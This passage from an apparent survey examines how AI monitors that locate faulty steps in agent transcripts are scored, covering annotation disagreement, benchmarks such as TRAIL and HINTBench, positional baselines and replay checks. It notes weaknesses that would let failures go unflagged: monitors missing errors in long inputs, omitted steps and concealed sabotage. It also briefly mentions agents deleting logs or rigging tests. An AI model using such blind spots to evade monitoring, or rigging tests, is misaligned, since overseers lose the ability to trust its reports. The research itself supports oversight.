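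A monitor's marks can also change with the amount of text it receives at once. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave three language models the same translations in three forms: as segments of 103 tokens on average (source and translation together), as whole documents of 507 tokens, and as groups of five documents with 2,713 tokens. The translations contained the same errors in each form, but the models marked fewer as the input grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 1,000 tokens of error reports per document when it read segment by segment, and about 300 when it read whole documents.

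Domhan and Zhu suspect that models are rarely trained on answers as long as a full list of errors would require. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of the answers were shorter than 516 tokens. Giving the models worked examples of matching length hardly helped. Giving them the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time kept the number of marks much steadier across document lengths, and brought the marks in long documents closer to those made by humans. Training GPT-4o on annotated texts of mixed lengths also largely removed the effect of length.

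All three models date from 2024, and even the longest inputs were far shorter than an agent transcript. Still, a published score for a transcript monitor should state how much text the monitor read per call, since the same model may catch most errors in chunks but miss many in whole runs. Asking about one step at a time can also miss omissions. Domhan and Zhu note that their version cannot penalise the omission of an entire sentence, and a monitor that judges single steps could likewise overlook a step the agent should have taken but didn't.

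Scoring was also difficult because the models quoted the faulty words without giving their position. In one test, about 14% of the quotations did not match a unique place in the text. The researchers assigned each repeated quotation to the unassigned place that overlapped most with the human marks. This is harmless in a short translation, but an agent may run the same command dozens of times, and only one of those runs may be improper. A monitor that quotes a transcript should therefore also give the step number.

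### Coarser units and soft labels

One way to handle poor agreement between annotators is to score larger units. Suppose an agent runs an improper 60-token command that returns 1,000 tokens of output, and five people annotate the offence. Two mark only the command, and three mark the output too. The token-level F1 between the short label and the long one is 120/1,120, or 0.11. If a tool call and its result count as one step, all five annotators agree completely.

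Scoring by step removes disputes about boundaries inside a step, but not disputes about whether the agent did anything wrong. Those may be common, since human annotators in the study by Kasner and colleagues left many real errors unmarked. Scoring larger units also hides mistakes. Perrella and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs matched or beat people at scoring whole translations, although people mostly still lead at marking spans. They suggest that a

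 false error in one place can offset a missed error elsewhere, leaving the overall score unchanged. Similarly, a monitor's verdict on a whole transcript can be correct even if it flagged the wrong steps.

Soft labels preserve the disagreement instead. Each token is labelled with the share of annotators who marked it, so the command gets 1.0 and its output 0.6. A majority vote would mark all 1,060 tokens of the command and output. Against that label, a monitor that marks only the command has an F1 of 0.11, and one that marks both parts has an F1 of 1.00. Averaging F1 over the five annotators gives 0.46 and 0.64. The second monitor still scores higher, but the gap is smaller because the annotators disagreed. If a monitor gives every token a suspicion score, the scorer can compare those scores with the shares directly.

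However, a share of 0.6 can mean either that everyone saw an offence and three people included the output, or that only three people saw an offence. Publishing each person's marks along with the shares lets readers tell which is the case. Soft labels also preserve annotators' mistakes. Macháček and colleagues recommend several independent annotations to deal with ambiguous language, but they trace other disagreements to inexperience, lapses of attention and gaps in the guidelines. Adding annotators would not fix those problems.

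Kasner and colleagues' crowdworkers took 129 seconds to annotate a text of about 118 words. At that pace, one person would need about 46 hours to annotate a transcript of 150,000 words, and five people would need a combined 230 hours. It would be faster to have two or more people name the offending steps, then collect repeated token-level marks only within the steps that someone named.

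## Benchmarks of agent transcripts with located errors

The annotation studies used texts of a few sentences or paragraphs. Five benchmarks apply the same method to whole agent transcripts, comparing a monitor's answers with human labels for where the agent went wrong.

| Benchmark | Transcripts | Mean length | What the labels mark | Clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 steps | One agent and one step | None |
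| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 steps | One agent and one step | None |
| TRAIL | 148 | 13 steps | Every faulty step, with error type | Almost none |
| HINTBench | 596 | 24 steps | Every unsafe step, with error type | 166 |
| TELBench | 1,000 | 12 stretches | Every faulty stretch | None |

Transcript lengths are hard to compare across benchmarks because what counts as one unit depends on each benchmark's log format. TRAIL's transcripts average only 13 steps but run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

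Four of the five benchmarks concern ordinary errors. In one LongRCA Bench transcript, for example, a travel-planning agent treats nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay, and no later check catches the mistake. The fifth, *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), collects failures that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as submitting a bank transfer without confirming the recipient. Even in *HINTBench*, the user's request is harmless and no attacker interferes, so none of the five benchmarks tests deliberate misbehaviour. An agent that conceals what it does would probably leave fewer signs, so scores on these benchmarks may overstate how well a monitor would locate sabotage.

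HINTBench is also the only one with enough clean transcripts to penalise false alarms on innocent runs.

### Naming one decisive step

Who&When, published in 2025, contains failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed them in the other 58. Each label names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have turned the failure into a success. The paper's monitor judges from the log what would have happened after the correction, without rerunning the agent.

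The target in LongRCA Bench is the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, which avoids the hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues took failed runs from tests of software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer services and web browsing, with 60% of them from travel planning. Twenty-two computer science students labelled the runs, and two experts settled disagreements. The task is hard for people too, since two students who labelled the same run independently chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

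Both benchmarks use step accuracy, the share of transcripts in which the monitor names exactly the labelled step. If t*ᵢ is the labelled step in transcript i, tᵢ the monitor's answer and N the number of transcripts, then accuracy within k steps is

(1/N) × (number of transcripts with |tᵢ − t*ᵢ| ≤ k),

and step accuracy is the case k = 0. Agent accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the monitor names the right agent.

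Agent accuracy can be fairly high even when a monitor rarely finds the right step. In a comparison by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from hand-designed agent teams and named the right agent 59.77% of the time and the right step 6.90% of the time. Each test used only 29 runs, so 6.90% is two runs, but the same gap appears with newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these on a fixed subset of 200 runs, using both a single prompt containing the whole log and their own method, RCTA.

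| Model | Agent, single prompt | Step, single prompt | Agent, RCTA | Step, RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | 17.0% | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.5% | 11.0% | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.5% | 7.5% | 60.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51.0% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 13.5% |

A team has only a few agents, so a monitor can often name the right one without finding the error. On the full benchmark, always naming the agent most often at fault in each source of runs gives an agent accuracy of 40.3%, not far below RCTA's 51.1%. On the customer-service runs, four of the six methods tested have the same agent accuracy, 82.4%, while their step accuracy ranges from 12.0% to 25.0%. Requiring the right agent as well as the right step lowers accuracy only slightly, because a monitor that finds the step nearly always names the agent that took it. For GPT-5.6 Sol with RCTA, accuracy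 drops from 30.0% to 29.5%.

RCTA first summarises segments of the log and uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with the instruction the acting agent received, and checks whether the error was already in the instruction. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its step accuracy is 41.8% on Who&When and 24.1% on the full LongRCA Bench. The five other methods score between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When and between 2.8% and 13.2% on LongRCA Bench.

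Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues blame many wrong answers on what they call downstream contamination. An early mistake leads to failed tool calls and retries, which look more suspicious than the mistake itself. Their method computes a suspicion score Sᵢ for each step from a model's internal representations, then replaces it with

Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where Bᵢ averages the scores of later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links each of them to step i, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suspicion thus flows back towards its likely source. Using the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the method reached a step accuracy of 47.6% on the algorithm-built teams of Who&When and 34.5% on the others, while the best rival using the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. These figures come from random halves of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with RCTA's.

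A tolerance of k steps either side of the labelled error accepts up to 2k + 1 steps, so it is more lenient on short transcripts than on long ones. Half the transcripts in Who&When have ten steps or fewer, so with k = 5 a monitor can be marked correct on all of those by naming a step near the middle. At LongRCA Bench's median length of 145 steps, the same window covers less than 8% of the transcript. A tolerance of one step is safer. It allows for disagreement over whether the fault lies in a tool call or in the message just before it, and it covers only 2% of a 145-step transcript, although it still covers 30% of a ten-step one.

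The mean distance between the monitor's answer and the labelled step is a poor substitute for either score, because a few large errors can dominate it. With Kimi K3, RCTA finds the exact step in 31.5% of runs and ECHO in 20.5%, yet their mean distances are almost equal, at 32.0 and 30.8 steps.

### Marking every fault and naming its type

A run can contain several faults, and three of the benchmarks label all of them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains transcripts of agents doing web research and software repair. Four annotators with software experience found 841 errors, about 5.7 per transcript, and labelled each with its location, type and level of impact. Machine-learning researchers then reviewed 63 transcripts and changed the labels on about 5% of the steps. Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions account for 353 of the errors, and the annotators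 rated about 44% of those as low impact. A monitor could therefore miss many of the errors in TRAIL without missing any serious ones.

TRAIL scores monitors on location accuracy, which requires reporting the right steps, and joint accuracy, which also requires the right error type. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) defines each as the share of the monitor's reported errors that are correct. Under these definitions, both measure precision, so a monitor that correctly reports just one obvious error in a transcript with six gets a perfect score.

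Madvil and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on whole transcripts. They also tested GPT-5.4 inside a framework that judges each step separately and adds a few checks on the whole run. Their own company, Deepchecks, built the framework.

| Monitor | Location, web research | Joint, web research | Location, software repair | Joint, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whole transcript | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
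| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole transcript | 0.336 | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole transcript | 0.259 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4, Deepchecks framework | 0.823 | 0.616 | 0.860 | 0.638 |

The top row comes from Deshpande and colleagues. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method of evaluation limits the results more than the model does. The low scores seem to understate the models' ability to recognise errors. On the software runs, GPT-5.4 reading whole transcripts had a location accuracy of only 0.070, but its F1 for naming which types of error occurred was 0.504.

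Part of the failure may come from monitors miscopying step identifiers. TRAIL identifies each step by a sixteen-character string, which the monitor must copy exactly. In the web-research runs, 383 of 977 steps contain a labelled error, so by the stated definition a monitor that reported every step would score about 0.39. All three 2026 models scored lower than that when they read whole transcripts, and poor judgement alone would hardly explain a result below chance. A framework that asks about one step at a time avoids the copying problem because it already has the step's identifier. Replacing the strings with short numbers would show how much of the gap remains.

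A language model wrote most of HINTBench's transcripts by composing a safe run and then inserting one to three faults. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidates, and Wang, Hou and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. They also added 60 transcripts modelled on audits of office agents. Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable but removes the doubtful cases that a deployed monitor would encounter.

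A reported step matches a labelled step if the two are within three steps of each other, a generous margin for transcripts that average 24 steps. Each reported step can match only once. Strict-F1 also requires the correct fault type, from a list of either five or twelve, and Loc-F1 does not. The results below cover the 536 fully synthetic transcripts. The verdict column is the average of the F1 scores for recognising safe and unsafe transcripts.

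| Monitor | Verdict | Loc-F1 | Strict-F1, five types | Strict-F1, twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes within 11 points of the human evaluators on the verdict but trails them by 30 points on location. The evaluators had trained alongside the annotators, which gave them an advantage, especially on Strict-F1. When several types fit the same step, the annotators chose one by a fixed order of priority that was not in the models' prompt. Strict-F1 therefore partly measures whether a model happens to follow the same convention.

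The clean transcripts make it possible to measure false alarms, which the other benchmarks cannot do. GPT-5.5 flagged about 40% of the safe transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 24%, when prompted to lean towards "unsafe" if in doubt. Verdict and location scores can also move in opposite directions. When Wang, Hou and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to high, its verdict score fell from 73.0 to 68.8 while its Loc-F1 rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

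HINTBench also reports exact match, the share of transcripts in which the verdict and the full list of steps and types are correct. An empty list is correct for a safe transcript, so a monitor that never reports anything gets 136 of 536 right, or 25.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 13.4% with five types. Qwen3-32B, which called two-thirds of the unsafe transcripts safe in the verdict test, gets 27.1%, the highest of any model. Exact match is informative only if the scorer reports it separately for safe and unsafe transcripts.

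### Micro and macro averages

HINTBench reports a pooled F1 (micro average), while TELBench averages F1 over transcripts (macro average). The micro average gives more weight to transcripts with many faults.

The word "macro" has other meanings in the same literature. HINTBench uses it for the average over safe and unsafe verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues use it for the average over their five sources of runs. Averaging over sources raises RCTA's step accuracy on the full LongRCA Bench from 24.1% to 28.3% for the same answers.

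### The TELBench experiment

Wang and colleagues built TELBench from 465 research questions. They ran each question with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 transcripts. They then divided each transcript into stretches that each had one local goal. Two language models proposed which stretches were faulty, and two experts from a pool of seven checked the proposals against the transcript.

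A stretch is faulty if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises an unsupported or mistaken judgement that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent corrected do not count. The experts found faults in 97.3% of runs with a wrong final answer and 36.9% of runs with a right one, so the final answer does not reliably show whether the work was sound.

Of the 1,890 transcripts with at least one fault, Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 whose faults a reader could verify from the transcript itself. They classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. The benchmark leaves out the 900 transcripts without a fault, which could have served as clean cases.

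Each monitor received the question and the text of the stretches, and returned the numbers of the faulty ones. The simplest method was a single prompt. Two others used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code as auditors. The fourth, DRIFT, is Wang and colleagues' own method and works in three passes:

1. It lists the claims that the agent made, where each first appeared and which later stretches relied on it.
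2. It checks whether the transcript supports each claim directly, weakly, not at all, or contradicts it.
3. It marks the stretches in which the agent committed to an unsupported claim or built on one.

The main scores are macro F1 and first-error accuracy, which is the share of transcripts where the earliest stretch the monitor marked is the earliest faulty one.

| Model and method | F1, easy | F1, hard | F1, all | First error, easy | First error, hard | First error, all |
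|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single prompt | 24.01 | 18.71 | 21.89 | 15.67 | 4.75 | 11.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 32.71 | 25.35 | 29.77 | 20.83 | 6.00 | 14.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT | 60.00 | 47.28 | 54.91 | 32.17 | 12.00 | 24.10 |
| GPT-5.4, DRIFT | 58.45 | 43.51 | 52.48 | 29.83 | 7.25 | 20.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DRIFT | 57.81 | 39.57 | 50.51 | 34.50 | 7.50 | 23.70 |
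| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DRIFT | 52.94 | 41.62 | 48.41 | 27.17 | 9.00 | 19.90 |

The best combination had a macro F1 of 54.91% and a first-error accuracy of 24.10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding faulty regions is a different ability from finding where the fault began.

One of their transcripts shows how a monitor can score well on F1 and still miss the first error. An agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues, and it made errors in four stretches of the transcript. In stretch 1 it settled on a match before checking it against the clues, and in stretch 3 it treated that match as a strong candidate. In stretch 7 it used a fact about the winner to satisfy a clue about the loser, and in stretch 8 it gave the wrong match as its answer. Most of the simpler methods marked only stretch 7, where the contradiction is plain, which gives an F1 of 0.40 and misses the first error.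 Marking stretches 3, 7 and 8 would raise F1 to 0.86 but still miss the first error. Marking only stretch 1 would find it, but F1 would again be 0.40. Stretch 7 may be the most useful one for a reviewer who wants quick confirmation that something is wrong, but a developer who wants to fix the agent needs stretch 1.

The gap between the two averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because first-error accuracy gives no partial credit. A monitor must mark the first faulty stretch and leave every earlier stretch unmarked. If it marks each faulty stretch with probability r and each innocent one with probability f, independently, and the first fault is in stretch m, its chance of success is

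r(1 − f)^(m−1).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT has a recall of 0.67 on the easy transcripts. Using that value for r, and assuming f = 0.1 and m = 6, the result is 0.40. The observed figure is 0.32. Much of the gap could therefore arise even if first errors were no harder to spot than later ones.

The cases where the two scores disagree about which system is better are more informative. On the hard transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher F1 with DRIFT than with Codex (41.62 against 33.23) but a lower first-error accuracy (9.00 against 10.50). Switching GPT-5.4 from Claude Code to DRIFT raised its F1 on those transcripts from 34.08 to 43.51 but left its first-error accuracy at 7.25. With DRIFT on all transcripts, GPT-5.4 has a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V3.2 but a lower first-error accuracy. These differences in first-error accuracy are small (six transcripts for Gemini), but they show that F1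 can rise a lot without any improvement in finding the first error.

Wang, Hou and colleagues found similar evidence on HINTBench when they cut unsafe transcripts off just after the first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 40% of the shortened transcripts, compared with 87.5% of the complete ones. Some of the drop is unsurprising, since a complete transcript may contain two or three faults and a shortened one contains only the first. The drop also fits the idea that models often recognise a fault by its consequences.

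### How accuracy changes with length

Zhang and colleagues sorted the LongRCA Bench transcripts into five groups by number of steps and computed the step accuracy of each method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout.

| Steps in transcript | Number of transcripts | Single prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
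| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

Every method does best on the shortest transcripts. The single prompt's overall accuracy of 7.6% averages fair performance on short transcripts with near-total failure on long ones. The choice of method also matters more as transcripts grow, since RCTA is 1.6 times as accurate as the single prompt in the shortest group and 12 times as accurate in the longest. A developer who tested only short transcripts might reasonably choose the simpler method and then find that it barely works on the long ones in deployment.

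The table does not isolate the effect of length, because the groups contain different tasks. RCTA's step accuracy is 38.3% on software-repair runs, which average 287 steps, but only 18.8% on travel-planning runs, which average 166. The software-repair runs probably explain why RCTA appears to improve in the longest group, although a five-point rise between groups of this size could also be chance. RCTA may do better on those runs because their logs contain explicit instructions from one agent to another, which the method is designed to check.

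A monitor would score somewhat lower on long transcripts even if it read them as carefully as short ones, because they contain more steps that it could mistake for the error.

On TELBench, F1 fell for both the single prompt and DRIFT as the number of stretches grew, but DRIFT scored higher at every length. The split into easy and hard transcripts doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the hard ones also contain subtler errors. TELBench also provides little evidence about very long inputs. Its single prompts averaged about 5,600 to 14,000 tokens per transcript, depending on the model, whereas TRAIL's software-repair transcripts average more than 600,000.

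Accuracy also falls with input length on TRAIL, where Deshpande and colleagues report a correlation of −0.38 for location accuracy and −0.29 for joint accuracy. Some transcripts are too long for a model to read. When models read each transcript whole, Madvil and colleagues had to exclude 22.6% of the software-repair transcripts for GPT-5.4 and 29.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such exclusions remove the hardest cases, and they mean each model is scored on a slightly different set of transcripts. Zhang and colleagues instead count a missing or invalid answer as wrong, which is the better rule for a monitor that has to cover every run.

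A scorer who splits results by length should therefore also separate them by task and state how many transcripts each group contains. The measure of length matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that, within the travel-planning and customer-service tasks, all six methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. The number of steps between the error and the end of the run had no consistent effect.

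## Audits of the transcript benchmarks

A monitor can reach a high step accuracy because it reads the transcript well, or because the labelled steps tend to fall in the same place. To tell the two apart, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares monitors with content-blind rules, which name a step by its position alone. The audit covers 14 splits (separately scored parts) of five benchmarks: Who&When; TRAIL; ProcessBench, which labels the first wrong step in solutions to maths problems; SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair; and SILENT-Bench, Naagarajan and Streif's own benchmark of failed customer-service runs. All the labels mark ordinary errors, not deliberate misbehaviour.

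### Positional lift

The audit needs only the length of each run, its labelled step and the monitor's answer. The procedure has four parts:

1. Score the rules that always name the first, the middle or the last step. Also compute the accuracy of a random guess, which is the average of 1/n over the runs, where n is a run's number of steps.
2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this with many random halves (2,000 in the audit) and average the results. Choosing and scoring a rule on the same runs would flatter it, especially in a small split.
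3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the monitor's step accuracy. The difference is the positional lift. Resample the runs to get a 95% interval, and use a paired permutation test to check how often a difference this large would arise by chance.
4. When comparing several monitors or splits, correct for the number of tests. The audit used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which here keeps the expected share of false findings among the results that pass at 5%.

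On the runs from algorithm-built teams in Who&When, a rule that ignores the transcript's content is about half as accurate as GPT-4o. The 126 runs average 8.7 steps. Always naming the first step is right in 20 of them, an accuracy of 0.159. GPT-4o is right in 38, an accuracy of 0.302 and a lift of 0.143 over the rule. Choosing the rule on one half of the runs and scoring it on the other lowers its accuracy to 0.141 and raises the lift to 0.161.

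A positive lift shows only that the monitor beat these three rules. Naagarajan and Streif also tried rules that always name the same step number. On this split, always naming the second step has a held-out accuracy of 0.260, and GPT-4o's lift over that rule is 0.04. A negative lift does not prove that a monitor ignored the text, because the monitor may have used the text and still picked the wrong step.

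### Which monitors beat the rules

| Split | Runs | Best of the three rules | Rule's accuracy | Best monitor, standard prompt | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILENT-Bench, retail, Llama 8B | 110 | Last | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Llama 8B | 34 | Last | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Llama 70B | 39 | Last | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | Last | 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |
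| Who&When, designed by people | 58 | Last | 0.12 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Who&When, built by an algorithm | 126 | First | 0.16 | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| TRAIL, web research | 113 | Middle | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The lifts in the table use the rule that did best on the whole split. In the first three rows, most of the agents gave up before finishing the task. In those cases the label marks where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step, so always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

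GPT-4o did worse than this rule in large part because it interpreted "decisive" differently from the labels. In the 32 Llama 70B runs with at least six steps, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times, apparently searching for an early cause, and matched the label only 6 times. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral-Small-24B that the label marks the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on the Llama 70B runs, still below the rule in both cases.

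In six of 30 comparisons between a method and its matching rule, the method passed the test after correction. All six involved language models judging maths solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, found the first wrong step in 52.0% of faulty solutions to school maths problems, compared with 19.3% for the best rule. The maths results show that the test can detect skill, but no method that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agent transcripts passed it.

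Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results on Who&When with the positional rules, and six kept a clear advantage. RAFFLES, a system that reasons about candidate faults, reached 0.516 on the algorithm-built teams, a lift of 0.357. The best result in the original Who&When paper on that split was 0.254, too close to the rule to count as an advantage. Its best result on the human-designed teams was 0.086, below the 0.121 for always naming the last step. This comparison is weaker than the main audit because it uses published totals and cannot match answers run by run. Two of the six successes, both on the human-designed teams, have intervals starting at only 0.02.

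In a newer study, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reached 47.6% on the algorithm-built teams, far above the 26.0% for always naming the second step. But only four of the nine methods they tested with Qwen3.5-9B scored above 26.0%. Each test used about 63 runs, so small differences from that baseline mean little.

Detection needs a similar check because failed runs in SILENT-Bench tend to be longer than successful ones, and counting steps alone gives an AUC of 0.716.

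### Verifying a decisive step by replay

Labelling a step as decisive makes a counterfactual claim that the agent could have succeeded before that step but not after it. Replay can test this claim. A task in SILENT-Bench counts as solved if the company's database ends in the right state. Naagarajan and Streif apply the correct changes to a fresh database to get the target state. They then rebuild the database as it stood after each step of a failed run and check whether the correct changes can still produce the target. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct changes can no longer do so.

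Irreversibly cancelling the wrong flight would count as a decisive step under this test, but handing the customer to a human without changing anything would not, because someone could still complete the task afterwards. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step when replayed. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In the other 530 failures, a label on the last step follows a convention for assigning blame.

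The last-step rule succeeded because of this convention. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best positional rule scored 0.442 and a random guess scored 0.425. The sample is too small to rank monitors, but it shows how much of the rule's accuracy came from how the labels were defined.

The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely between benchmarks. It was 87.4% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, another customer-service test, and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure counts a run as recoverable only if the known repair, applied to the agent's version of the code, makes the tests pass. If the repair only has to fit the changed files, 52.4% of the runs count as unrecoverable. A benchmark that labels one decisive step should therefore publish its replay test and the share of runs that have such a step. It should also score the remaining runs separately, since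 a monitor that reports no decisive step in them may be right.

This kind of replay checks whether a step caused the task to fail, which is a poor test for misbehaviour. Deleting a log may not affect the task, and rigging the tests may make a failed run look successful. To verify these offences, the scorer would need to replay the run and check a different outcome, such as whether the log still exists or whether the original tests pass.

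### Graded blame

Many failures have no single point where success becomes impossible. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead estimate how much each step lowers the chance of success. They restart the agent many times from each of a series of points in a failed run and count how often it succeeds. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the share of the failure that belongs to step t is

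(V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0).

Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 0.8, drops to 0.6 at step 10, to 0.1 at step 20 and to 0 at the last step. The three steps get 25%, 62.5% and 12.5% of the blame, whereas a single label would record only step 20. The shares always add up to 100%, although a step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share.

Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed software-repair runs 15,576 times in total. They also asked four language models to name the first mistake in each run. The measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of the 162 steps the models named (66%). A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labels checked. Some of these labels may still be right, because the estimates used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to 0.18, so a real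 drop of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed.

Restarting at a point chosen from the measured curve also raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a point labelled by a model lowered it slightly. But the curve was measured for one agent, and another might have recovered from the same mistake. Measuring it also takes many restarts, about 331 per failed run.

Replays also need to be checked against the original run, because comparing them only with one another can miss faults. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The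 saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it made every copy match the original.

Shen and colleagues checked for such mismatches by comparing each replayed result with the recorded one. They reproduced 70 of 94 runs and dropped the rest, so their findings apply to runs that replay reliably.

### More than one defensible answer

One label is not enough for a run with several faults, even if the replay is reliable. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81.1% of 143 TRAIL transcripts had more than one labelled error span, with a mean of four. If each transcript kept only one label, a monitor that named a different genuine error would be marked wrong.

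Experts also disagree about which steps are faults. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently judged every step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a fault, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The paper argues that a run can have several reasonable explanations. If an agent searches the web for an answer it could have computed, one expert may see a mistake and another an acceptable plan.

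Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. The monitor also returns a ranking, which comes from running a model several times and counting how often it marks each step. The score, nDCG, gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top. In its simplest form it is

nDCG = (1/Z) Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the share of experts who marked the monitor's i-th step, and Z is the value of the sum for the best possible ranking.

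Suppose all three experts mark step 12, two mark step 30 and one marks step 7. A monitor that ranks the steps 30, 12, 7 scores 0.92, and one that returns only step 7 scores 0.21. If the benchmark had labelled only step 12, step accuracy would mark both monitors' top answers wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an nDCG of 0.58 over the first five ranks on hand-designed agent teams, where a random ranking scored 0.24, and 0.80 on automatically built teams, where a random ranking scored 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That may be partly true, but nDCG gives partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with step accuracies. A random ranking is also easier to beat than the best positional rule, and o3-mini scored slightly below the random ranking on the automatically built teams.

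Some steps that only one expert marked may also have been marked by mistake. MP-Bench asks each expert to explain the fault and say what the agent should have done, so readers can judge these cases for themselves.

### Injected errors

Causing the failure deliberately also avoids disputed labels. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the run continue, so the step to blame is known. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

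The injected errors can be easy to spot from wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on word frequencies that scores each step separately, without seeing the task or the rest of the run. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent, ALFAgent, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them after reading whole runs. The classifier also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of another agent. The faulty steps may state the mistake plainly, or the injection may leave a characteristic wording, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

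ALFAgent has a clearer flaw. In 310 of its 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A positional rule would not have revealed the flaw, since choosing between the last two steps was right in only 2 of the 311 runs. A benchmark with injected errors therefore also needs baselines that are given only part of the text, such as one step at a time, or only whether a step contains reasoning.

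The mix of injected and natural errors can also affect which method scores higher. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%, but on natural errors GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier found 20.0%. The two kinds of error came partly from different types of task, which may explain some of the difference. Reporting a separate score for each kind would at least prevent the ranking from depending on the benchmark's mix.

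### Faulty labels in TRAIL

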